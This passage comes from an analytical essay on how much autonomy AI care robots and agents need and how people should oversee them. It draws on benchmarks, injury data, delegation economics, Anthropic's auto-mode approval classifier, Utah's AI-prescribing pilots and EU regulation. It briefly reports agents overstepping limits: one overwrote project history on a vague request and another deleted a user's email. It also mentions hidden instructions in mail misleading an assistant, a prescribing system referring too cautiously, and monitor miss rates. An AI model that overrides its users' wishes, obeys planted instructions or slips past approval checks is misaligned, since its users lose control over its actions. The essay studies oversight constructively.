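The AI models that may run such robots have had more testing, although most tests measure how hard a problem they can solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could get easy questions right every time. It used 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results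 to calculate how often it would get a question and its three variants right on four tries each, or 16 times in a row.

The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 right only 86% of the time on average. If errors had been random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have got all 16 right 61% of the time. But the errors were clustered, and across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A care robot that makes errors like these might misread the same pill box every morning, which is more dangerous than an occasional slip but gives the daughter more chances to notice.

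Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged where something was or which way it pointed, and also miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision. A care robot that thought for longer before acting might therefore still count two tablets as three.

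These results don't supply a value for $p$. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so everyday error rates should be lower. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try, and nobody tested whether people could get 16 in a row right. The models also had only one picture, whereas a robot can walk round the table and look again.

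Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics centre in Shenzhen, thinks the greatest challenge for a home robot is to keep completing tasks safely and reliably as the home changes around it, rather than to perform any single action. Gong (2026) interviewed him for *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, a Chinese report on home robots. In Figure's test, Helix 2.5 failed at 44% of chores in unfamiliar homes, but most of those failures would have done no worse than leave a towel badly folded, so a success rate for chores is not much use for estimating harm.

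### Injuries at home

Injuries in ordinary homes add up to very large totals. According to the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*, American emergency departments treated 15.1 million people in 2024 for injuries involving consumer products, mostly everyday ones that people often assume are safe. The Council notes that the products may not have caused the injuries. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors were involved in about 3.1 million of the injuries, with the highest rates among people over 65 and children under five.

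Floors have no autonomy, so these figures support only the first half of P5, that a harmless-looking setting can have a high total risk. Estimates for home robots would be more useful. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission produces the national estimates from a sample of 100 hospitals, 77 of which reported in 2024, and sorts them by product type. But if someone trips over a robot vacuum, the product type doesn't show whether it was cleaning by itself or somebody had left it in the hall.

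Robot injuries are better recorded in factories than in homes. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing. There seems to be no comparable count for home robots, so nobody can yet say whether home robots injure people more or less often than the machines they replace.

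Recalls give some idea of the hazards but not of how common they are. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 machines whose batteries could overheat. CPSC (2008) announced the recall of about 530 LawnBott robotic mowers because the blades kept turning when someone lifted the machine and a foot could get past the shield. None of these faults had much to do with the robots' decisions.

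Tests of robotic mowers come closer to measuring bad decisions. The Star (2018) describes a test by Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, in which all eight mowers recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two drove over dummy feet representing those of a crawling child. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, researchers put dead hedgehogs in the path of various mowers. All but one of the mowers had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and some models then injured it. They were more likely to damage smaller hedgehogs. The researchers recommend 50 trials for each model because fewer left too much uncertainty. Even 50 trials without an injury would be compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 6%.

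The mower tests also reveal a weakness in the formula, which treats the chance of an error and the harm it does as separate. A crawling child is harder for a mower to detect than a standing one, and easier to injure. Similarly, a robot in the flat that has learned how people move mostly from healthy adults may be worst at predicting what an unsteady woman of 85 will do.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

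Software alone can be part of a dispute about serious harm. Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters, many of them created by users. It has faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the families claim their teenage children killed or harmed themselves after using the service. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN story, describes claims that the app contributed to the suicides and to other mental health problems.

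State attorneys general went further in an October 2026 notice to the bankruptcy court, alleging that the company had marketed the product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that this notice is not a lawsuit, and it isn't a court's finding either.

The families sued, the company filed for bankruptcy, and its chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory problems. WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) also mentions a mediated settlement with one teenager's family. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding what caused the death, so it neither proves nor disproves the family's claim.

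The attorneys general put the number of monthly users at more than 20 million. Some people in a group that large will be in crisis in any month, whatever apps they use, so deaths among users are not enough to show that the chatbots caused them. But with that many users, even very rare failures would matter. If each user had ten conversations a month, and one conversation in a million made a crisis worse, chatbots would make a crisis worse 200 times a month.

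If the families are right, their cases are strong evidence for P5. The chatbots couldn't unlock a door or spend anyone's money, so they had almost no authority in the usual sense. But they could talk with children about nearly anything, in private, where a parent was unlikely to notice a bad reply. In the formula, that means a low $c$ and, for a child in distress, a very high $h$.

### One update, a million homes

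If errors in different homes are independent, as assumed so far, a million robots that each take 200 actions a day, with one harmful error per 10,000 actions, would together make about 20,000 harmful errors a day, give or take a few hundred. Hospitals, families and the manufacturer could plan for that.

A faulty update can make the robots fail together. Suppose the manufacturer sends out an update every month, and one in 100 has a fault that causes one extra harmful error in every home before the company withdraws it. On average, this adds 120,000 errors a year to the usual 7.3 million, an increase of less than 2%. But when a faulty update arrives, it causes a million errors on the same day, about 50 times the usual daily number.

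The timing matters because people need help to recover from errors, and they all need it at once. An operator who looks after six robots and spends four minutes on each call can normally cope. If all six robots call at the same moment, the last home waits 20 minutes, and other operators can't take the call because their robots are calling too. The daughter may also be calling the same helpline.

Such faults have already reached ordinary homes. In January 2016, a software bug drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left their owners without heating. Martin reports in *Product recall* that two models of Husqvarna robot mower posed a fire risk because of how they charged, a fault that came with the model regardless of what its owner did.

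Thermostats can fail together even though they need little breadth, so correlated failure is mainly a result of shared software. Breadth makes it harder to prevent. Before sending out an update, engineers can check that a thermostat still turns on the heating at every temperature it should, but they can't check a care robot in every situation it might meet. A change that makes the robot more polite could also make it give up sooner when the mother refuses lunch. Instructions hidden in a message can also mislead an assistant that reads the household's mail, and a sender can easily send the same message to many homes.

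Buying robots from different companies would help less than one might expect, because their models can make the same mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models, which came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed the same version of a question about spatial relationships, although they did well on the other three. Human carers also share some mistakes, especially if they trained on the same course, but a tired carer can affect only the homes she visits that day.

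### The harm of going without help

Even so, the sceptic has a good case, because most household errors are minor and easy to notice and fix. The mother can send back the wrong cardigan, and somebody can sweep up a broken mug. In Anthropic's sample of software agents, fewer than one action in 100 looked irreversible. If people caught 99% of the home robot's errors, only 0.073 a year would do harm, close to the 0.05 a year for the dangerous procedure.

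But people will probably catch the smallest share of errors in homes like the mother's, where robots need the most autonomy. She may not notice that the robot has brought the wrong tablets, and by the time her daughter gets home there may be no sign of the mistake.

People hurt themselves doing housework too. Saadat and Karbakhsh (2011), in *Spring cleaning as a safety risk*, surveyed households in Tehran and found 3.8 spring-cleaning injuries per 1,000 people, including 1.6 per 1,000 serious enough for the person to seek medical care. A robot that cleaned high windows might occasionally injure someone by dropping a bucket, but people would no longer have to climb ladders to clean those windows themselves.

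The more important comparison is between an afternoon with the robot and an afternoon when nobody comes. Suppose that 1,000 women like the mother spend their afternoons alone, and that 300 of them have a serious accident in a year. If robots in their flats prevented a quarter of these accidents, they would spare 75 women. With the earlier figures, in which one error in 1,000 is serious, the robots would cause about seven serious accidents. Keeping them out of the flats to avoid those seven would do much more harm than good. If the robots made serious errors ten times as often, they would cause about as many serious accidents as they prevented.

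Public records will tend to leave out one side of this trade-off. A robot that injures someone may lead to a lawsuit or a recall, but nobody issues a safety notice when a woman skips lunch because no one was there to make it. Regulators who looked only at reported accidents would therefore judge care robots too harshly, unless families also failed to report most of the robots' mistakes.

Sometimes, though, the alternative to a care robot is a set of simpler devices. If a pill dispenser, a stove that switches itself off and a fall pendant would together have spared 50 of those 75 women, the robot's added benefit is sparing the other 25. It would still cause about seven serious accidents, so the case for it would be much weaker, though on these figures it would still do more good than harm.

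## Choosing oversight to fit the autonomy a task needs

According to the first half of C2, people should choose how to oversee a machine based on both the autonomy its job requires and the stakes. Economists model a similar choice, in which a boss decides how much freedom to give a subordinate who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. In their model, variety and stakes are relevant to different questions.

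### A rule, a free choice or a cap

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits the economist Bengt Holmström with introducing this "delegation problem" in 1977. The boss can't see the facts the right decision depends on. In the version that Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study in *Optimal delegation*, she also can't promise payments that depend on what the subordinate does, so she can only fix the set of decisions he may choose from.

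Suppose the mother's nap should last between 30 and 90 minutes, depending on how she slept last night and whether her son is coming. Every length in that range is equally likely to be right. The robot can work out the right length but always lets her sleep slightly too long, by the same amount, perhaps because its makers trained it on ratings from people who hated being woken. Let $w$ be the width of the range and $b$ the robot's error, both in hours. The loss is the square of the error in the nap's length, so waking her 12 minutes late is four times as bad as waking her six minutes late.

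The daughter's best fixed rule is to wake her mother after an hour, in the middle of the range. The average loss is then $w^2/12$, the variance of a uniform distribution. If the robot chooses freely, its error is always $b$ and the loss is $b^2$. Free choice therefore beats the rule when

$$\frac{w^2}{12} > b^2, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \sqrt{12}\,b \approx 3.5\,b.$$

The daughter can do better still by letting the robot choose but setting a latest time, or cap. The best cap is $w-b$ above the bottom of the range. The robot then runs into the cap whenever the right length lies in the top $2b$ of the range, and the cap falls exactly in the middle of that stretch. For those naps the robot is as often early as late, and the average loss is $(2b)^2/12 = b^2/3$. For all other naps it is still $b^2$. The average over all naps is

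$$\left(1-\frac{2b}{w}\right)b^2 + \frac{2b}{w}\cdot\frac{b^2}{3} \;=\; b^2 - \frac{4b^3}{3w}.$$

This holds when the robot's error $b$ is less than $w/2$. If the error is any larger, the daughter cannot do better than the fixed rule.

With $b = 0.1$, or six minutes, the losses are as follows.

| Width of the range | Fixed rule | Free choice | Choice with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes ($w = 1$) | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
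| 18 minutes ($w = 0.3$) | 0.0075 | 0.0100 | 0.0056 |
| 12 minutes ($w = 0.2$) | 0.0033 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |

When the right length could fall anywhere within a one-hour range, letting the robot choose removes 88% of the loss, and adding a cap at 84 minutes removes a little more. When the range is only 12 minutes wide, the robot would always choose a length above the cap, so the cap acts as a fixed rule. The cap matters most for ranges between these two, where it clearly beats both free choice and a fixed rule.

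Holmström proved that, under these assumptions, an interval does at least as well as any more complicated set of permitted choices. Alonso and Matouschek found the conditions under which an interval is best in a much wider class of problems, and showed that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Ball and Gao note that a more biased agent should get a lower cap. So the daughter should let the robot decide more when the right answer varies more, and less when the robot's judgement is further from her own.

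### When a person is worth paying for

To include the stakes, suppose an error costs $s$ pounds times the square of its length in hours. The fixed rule then costs $s\,w^2/12$ per nap and the capped choice costs $s\,(b^2 - 4b^3/3w)$. Since $s$ multiplies both, raising the stakes makes both options more expensive but doesn't change which one costs less.

The stakes do matter to a third option, which is to have a person decide. Suppose a person always decides correctly, at a cost of $c$ each time. If $L$ is the lower of the losses from the other two options, she is worth paying for when

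$$s\,L > c.$$

If each decision takes £1 worth of the daughter's time and the range is an hour wide, she should decide for herself only when a one-hour error would cost more than about £115. If the robot could only follow the fixed rule, she should step in once a one-hour error would cost more than £12.

The same formula explains why people can leave the shutdown valve to a fixed rule. Its stakes are enormous, but the right response hardly varies. If $w$ were 0.001, paying £1 for a separate decision each time would be worthwhile only if $s$ were above £12 million. A plant's designers can shrink $w$ further by choosing a better measurement.

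The division isn't perfect, because variety also affects $L$ and therefore the point at which a person becomes worth paying for. And if P4 is true, $c$ may be very high in the mother's flat, since the daughter would have to leave work. Letting the robot choose within its cap would then be the cheapest of the model's three options, even when mistakes are costly. But it could still cost more than the job is worth, in which case nobody should give the robot the job.

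### What the model leaves out

The daughter doesn't know $b$ when she buys the robot. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. The average of $b$ is still 0.1, but the average of $b^2$ is 0.02, so the expected loss from free choice is twice what it was before. Free choice is now better than the rule only when the range is wider than 29 minutes, up from 21. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* examines whether a boss in this position should offer different degrees of freedom to suit different agents. If large errors hurt her disproportionately enough, she should set the same cap for everybody. That would suit a manufacturer, who could ship every robot with the same limit.

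The model also assumes that the robot already knows the right answer, when in practice it may have to go and look. Ball and Gao study an agent that has to spend effort to find out. The best set of permitted choices may then exclude the one the agent would make without looking, to give it a reason to look. For example, the daughter could forbid the robot to wake her mother after exactly an hour, so that it has to find out whether earlier or later would be better, even though an hour would sometimes have been right. A robot may have no equivalent of laziness, but one trained to save time or battery might well not check.

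Rare disasters are a more serious problem for the model. If an error of one hour costs £10, the capped choice costs 9p per nap and the fixed rule 83p. But suppose a robot free to choose how it wakes the mother has a one-in-a-million chance per nap of doing £1 million of harm, for instance by tipping her out of her chair. That adds £1 to the expected cost of the capped choice, which makes the fixed rule cheaper. High stakes can therefore count against discretion if discretion allows a kind of harm that the rule excludes. Often the daughter can remove that harm without removing the choice, by letting the robot speak to her mother but not pull at her.

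Finally, real supervisors don't always decide correctly. If the daughter pays attention only half the time and otherwise lets the robot's choice stand, the threshold for involving her doubles from £115 to about £230. How much attention people pay depends heavily on how often a machine prompts them.

### Approval, one action at a time

The most obvious form of oversight is to make an AI ask before every action. This requires a person who is present, understands what they are approving and keeps reading the requests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) names two typical weaknesses of designs that keep a person in the loop: approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests, and automation bias, in which they trust the machine's suggestions too readily. It also defines an AI agent as a system that people check much less often than it acts, so software that needs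 approval for every step would hardly count as one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's programming agent accept 93% of its requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of approval fatigue. But the figure alone can't prove it, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% of them were fine. Proving it would require a count of the dangerous actions users let through, which Anthropic doesn't give.

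Anthropic reports error rates for the model it built to approve actions in place of the user. In auto mode, the agent may read files and edit those in its project without approval, and this model judges most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it let 17% through. With only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double.

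Approving every action is dull work when few are dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who approves 10,000 actions has to find ten bad ones among 9,990 good ones. At these rates, the second model would block about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see 48 requests, about one in six of them dangerous, and would have far more reason to read each one. But she would never see the two dangerous actions the model missed. Anthropic says that auto mode may be a step backwards for anyone who had been reading every request carefully.

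In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic treats whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That rule suits programming, where users can say fairly exactly what they want. A request like "Look after my mother this afternoon" doesn't name any action, so under the same rule the robot would have permission for almost nothing.

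### Approval in advance

The daughter could instead approve some actions in advance and have the robot ask about the rest. She would then think through the list once instead of answering requests all afternoon. But an entry that looks harmless can permit a great deal. For convenience, Claude Code's users often allow all commands that run a common programming language, and such a command can do nearly anything. Auto mode suspends these blanket permissions while it is on, though Anthropic concedes that its list of them is inevitably incomplete. In the flat, "Fetch what she asks for" would be a blanket permission because it covers the bread knife and the stepladder as well as her glasses.

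Another arrangement has the machine stop and ask when it is unsure, so a person only has to be reachable. But this fails when the machine is confidently wrong, for example if it mistakes a stroke for a nap. Auto mode also has a cruder trigger. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and refers the matter to the user. If no user is available, the program shuts down. Shutting down is a good default for a programming job, which can wait, but not for a care robot when the person it looks after has just wandered out of the house.

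With remote help, a paid operator takes the call instead, which works only if one is free and the connection holds.

### Limits, undo periods and later review

Some forms of oversight don't need anyone's attention during the afternoon. Limits on a machine's force, spending or reach are the closest practical equivalent of the cap in the delegation model. The robot might grip no harder than a child can, have no payment card and be unable to open the tablet drawer. Somebody has to choose these limits beforehand and make sure the robot can't get round them. A lock does this better than an instruction, as an agent showed when it deleted Summer Yue's email.

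Limits fail in two ways. They don't prevent harm from inaction, since a robot too weak to hurt the mother is also too weak to help her up. They also have to be updated as the job grows. Anthropic describes this problem with sandboxes, which isolate an agent in one part of the computer. Sandboxes are safe, but each new ability has to be configured, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Similarly, barring the robot from the kitchen keeps it from scalding anyone, but the daughter has to lift that limit if she wants it to make tea.

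An undo period is a delay before an action becomes final. Claude Code may edit a project's files without asking largely because software keeps the earlier versions, so a user can inspect and reverse the changes. In the flat, the robot could put everything it took for rubbish into a box for the daughter to check and empty each evening, which would let her recover the hearing aid wrapped in a tissue. But she may stop checking after a month of finding only tissues. An undo period also doesn't help once her mother has swallowed a tablet or a stranger is in the hall.

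Later review requires the least human attention while the robot works, since people can read the record whenever it suits them. However, it can only help prevent a repeat of an accident, not the first one. The record also leaves out whatever the robot failed to notice. A reviewer who reads "14:10, resident resting" can't tell whether she was resting or ill.

### Prescribing for acne in Utah

These forms of oversight can also follow one another, with people checking less as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system do a narrow, low-stakes task, prescribing acne treatments to adults. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that patients answer a questionnaire, scan their faces from five angles and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*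 (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved skin treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

For the first 100 patients, a doctor has to approve each prescription before the patient receives it. From then until about the 500th patient, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the middle stage and a weekly sample in the last. ABC News, citing the company, Nolla Health, reports that two doctors approve each prescription in the first stage and that reviews take place at least weekly in the middle stage. In the last stage, it reports, doctors check a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

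To move up a stage, the system must agree with the doctors 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a company that misses a target doesn't advance. The office asks for more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Its contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service.

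A hundred patients can't establish much. If the true rate at which doctors agree with the system is 96%, roughly what Nolla Health reports from earlier cases, the system would reach at least 95 agreements in 100 about four times in five. A worse system, with a true rate of 92%, would still reach 95 nearly one time in five. And even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could be as high as about 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for a skin cream, because serious harm is already unlikely and most patients can stop using it if it stings, but it would be poor evidence for a heart drug.

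The last stage depends even more on low stakes. If one in 100 prescriptions has a fault and doctors check 20 a month, their sample will contain a faulty one in fewer than one month in five.

The early stages of Utah's older pilot revealed disagreement between doctors as well as between doctors and the AI. In the pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. As first designed, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Doctors employed by the company agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. They asked for more information about the rest, but a second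 doctor who reviewed those cases usually thought the renewal was fine. If two doctors disagree that often about doubtful cases, a system could miss a 95% target without being any worse than a doctor.

The system declined to renew in 28% of cases and referred them to a doctor. The doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these, and one of the company's founders said the company could tune it to approve more. That change may be reasonable, but it needs monitoring. The state considers a referral to be the system working correctly, and it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring less. Even so, each referral costs the company money because it takes up a doctor's time.

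### Whether staging works for open-ended jobs

The state has since changed the rule for advancing Doctronic's pilot. It used to require that patients fill 250 prescriptions in total, and now requires 250 for each group of medicines, presumably because 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets are little evidence of how well Doctronic handles antidepressants. Requiring 250 cases of each situation would be impractical for a care robot. If the mother refuses lunch once a week, 250 refusals would take nearly five years, and 250 cases of a situation that comes up once in three years would take 750 years.

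A manufacturer with a million robots could collect 250 cases of almost anything within days. As with shared rules, though, this helps only where the right response is the same in every home. Updating the model also makes the older evidence less relevant.

Reviewing the robot's work is also harder. A doctor can look at a set of face scans, a questionnaire and a prescription in a few minutes, but the record of the robot's afternoon is four hours long. Doctors also broadly agree on what good acne treatment is, while the mother and daughter may disagree about whether the robot was right to stay silent when she climbed on a chair.

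Staging works better if it is based on the robot's actions instead of the situations it meets. Nobody can list everything that might happen in an afternoon, but the list of ways a particular robot could do serious harm is much shorter, and the daughter can block most of them at first. For the first fortnight, she might work from home and have the robot ask before it uses the kettle or answers the door. If all goes well, it could then use the kettle alone while she reads the record each evening, and later once a week. The tablet drawer could stay locked for good. This would widen the robot's authority step by step but let it use its full breadth from the start, as the delegation model would suggest for a job with so many right answers.

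The list will leave something out, such as carrying a heater into the bedroom because the mother says she is cold. That probably won't come up in a fortnight. Limiting what the robot can lift and which rooms it may take things into would cover some of these cases without anyone having to think of each one.

### A plan for the afternoon

For the mother's afternoon, the daughter might settle on something like this.

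| What happens | What the robot does by itself | Who else decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses lunch | Offers it again later, or suggests something else | The mother | It leaves food out and tells the daughter that evening |
| She falls asleep | Chooses when to wake her, up to the 84-minute cap | Nobody | If she can't be roused, it calls an ambulance |
| The living room is untidy | Clears cups; puts possible rubbish in a box | The mother, about her photographs and jigsaw; the daughter, about the box | It leaves things where they are |
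| Her tablets are due | Reminds her; a locked dispenser releases the dose | The daughter, after a second missed dose | It calls the pharmacist and never offers a double dose |
| She climbs on a chair | Warns her and offers to fetch what she wants | The mother | It stays near, and calls for help if she falls |
| She falls and can't get up | Calls an ambulance, then the daughter | Nobody | The ambulance comes anyway |
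| A man comes about the boiler | Asks his name and firm; checks the calendar | The mother, with the daughter on the phone | It suggests that he come back, but can't stop her letting him in |
| She puts on her coat to catch a bus | Talks to her and finds out where she is going | The mother, unless the daughter has good reason to think she doesn't understand the danger | It calls a neighbour, and emergency services if she is lost or in danger |

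The robot makes most of the varied decisions alone, including how to offer lunch, what to clear and what to say, because the right answers differ widely and mistakes do little harm. The stakes are high when calling an ambulance, but the right response hardly varies, so a fixed rule works well and waiting for approval would only lose time. The rule will sometimes send an ambulance to a woman who has sat down on the floor to sort photographs, so the robot should first ask her whether she is hurt.

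The daughter gives her attention to the few events where stakes and variety are both high, such as the man at the door. If she can spare 5% of a four-hour afternoon, she has 12 minutes, enough for three four-minute calls. She should count the calls for a few weeks. If she usually gets more than three an afternoon, she will start answering without listening, just as programmers click "approve", and the plan will work less well than it appears to. In that case, she could hand some decisions to the robot or her mother, or pay somebody to share the calls.

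The bus is the hardest case. The robot can't block the mother's way, for the same reason that it can't stop her from climbing on a chair. It has perhaps five minutes while she looks for her gloves. If the daughter is in a meeting and the neighbour is out, the robot can keep talking to the mother and call the emergency services, but they may take half an hour to arrive. The plan lacks a person who can reach the flat in time, and changing the robot's settings wouldn't fix that. If the daughter can't find someone, she shouldn't leave her mother alone with the robot on days when her mother is likely to go out.

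## Whether risk tiers should count autonomy

The daughter can change her plan after a few weeks of counting calls, but a regulator has to set duties for thousands of products, often before anyone has used them. Regulators usually do this by sorting products into risk tiers. According to the second half of C2, the sorting should consider how much autonomy a job requires as well as how much harm an error could do.

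### Sorting by use or by autonomy

Most existing risk tiers depend on what a system is for. Syed and colleagues, for example, propose four tiers for AI agents based on the likely consequences of failure. Healthcare, infrastructure and legal systems are critical, because failures there may cause irreversible harm. Deploying code and managing financial accounts are high-risk, scheduling is moderate-risk, and looking up information is low-risk.

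Sorting systems into risk tiers by use works well when a system has one narrow use, but less well when its tasks are open-ended. In a single afternoon, the care robot might look up a television programme, move a hairdresser's appointment and decide whether a sleeping woman needs an ambulance, and these tasks belong in three different tiers. A regulator could put the robot in the tier of its most dangerous use, but then duties meant for a clinical system would also apply when it looks up a television programme.

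The alternative is to sort systems by how much they decide for themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take this furthest in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank agents by how much control people have handed over, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code by itself. They argue that the risks to people rise with autonomy, and that nobody should build the most autonomous kind. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people checked other warning systems and found none.

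That is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it depends on the stakes as much as on autonomy. An agent that wrote its own code to sort holiday photos on a computer with no network connection would be in the same forbidden class. The shutdown valve would rank near the bottom because it never chooses what to do next. Many programming agents already write and run code, usually within limits that people set. The argument is more convincing against agents without such limits.

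### What the EU AI Act counts

The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for systems it classes as "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The products covered are those that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

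The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two conditions for the product route. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself, and the law must require an outside assessment of that product. Under the draft, some products meet the second condition even if the maker can avoid an outside assessment by following official standards. AI is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

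For example, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide or a fire, but software that learns when to turn on the heating is not if the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill. The Commission expects most smart home appliances to fall outside the class, except products such as door locks and thermostats whose failure could endanger someone, particularly a child or a vulnerable user. A cold flat in January could be dangerous for the mother, so a company that sells thermostats to older people may have duties that other sellers do not have.

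Neither condition mentions autonomy, though it plays a small role in determining which uses are on the list. Article 6 exempts some systems in the eight areas if they do only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a decision that a person will make. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it before adding a use to the list.

Autonomy matters more once a system is in the high-risk class. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. EU law therefore already combines stakes and autonomy, but autonomy counts mainly after the stakes have put a system in the high-risk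 class. Article 14 does not apply to systems outside that class, however much they decide alone, and C2 would make the most difference to those systems.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The first were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A type of system already on sale by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If a robot's maker updates its software every month, the robot's exemption will depend on which updates count as significant.

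### Which rules apply to a care robot

A care robot's legal class depends heavily on what its maker says it is for. A machine with motors and moving parts normally comes under the EU's machinery law. Household appliances such as robot vacuums come under separate laws on electrical and radio equipment, and a maker might argue that a robot that mostly tidies is a household appliance. If the maker says the robot monitors a disease or compensates for a disability, it becomes a medical device. If that device needs an outside assessment, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to it directly from August 2028.

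If the robot is machinery, the rules for it will change twice. The EU Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive and apply from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including human oversight, that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that until then, the general health and safety requirements apply in full, even though there are no official machinery standards for AI yet.

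The new requirements will cover a care robot only if its AI counts as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment when a machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. The software that stops the robot's arm when the mother steps in front of it performs a safety function, though lawyers could argue about whether a model that stopped learning at the factory is self-evolving. The software that judges whether she is napping or ill could matter more to her than the arm does, but it may fall outside this rule if the maker describes it as a convenience.

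The Machinery Regulation also bars machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". This rule is easy to apply to a robot vacuum, whose task is cleaning and whose space is the floor. A care robot's work is open-ended in the way P1 describes, so its maker has to either define the task so widely that the rule forbids very little, or list the chores and leave out any that nobody foresaw.

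The technical standard ISO 13482, first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servants, and excludes medical devices. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots in general. The 2014 edition treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, which makers can reduce by making decisions more reliable or limiting the harm from wrong ones. IEC 63310, published in 2025, covers how well assisted-living robots perform their functions. Neither standard sorts robots into risk tiers by autonomy.

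### Certificates and permissions

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from the user as operator to the user as observer, and would certify an agent's level separately from the harm it could do. A developer would give an outside body an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate that holds only while the agent's model, tools and environment stay the same. They give no formula for combining the level with harm, but a developer could use the certificate in a wider safety argument, for instance that an agent is acceptable in a risky setting because it always consults its user.

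They also warn against assuming that a higher level of autonomy is more dangerous. An agent that can earn money by itself and one that can do so after a single click of approval pose similar risks.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that uses two scales. Five capability levels run from C1, a model that recognises patterns, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Five levels of allowed autonomy describe what the company lets a system do:

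- A1: do one task when a person calls it.
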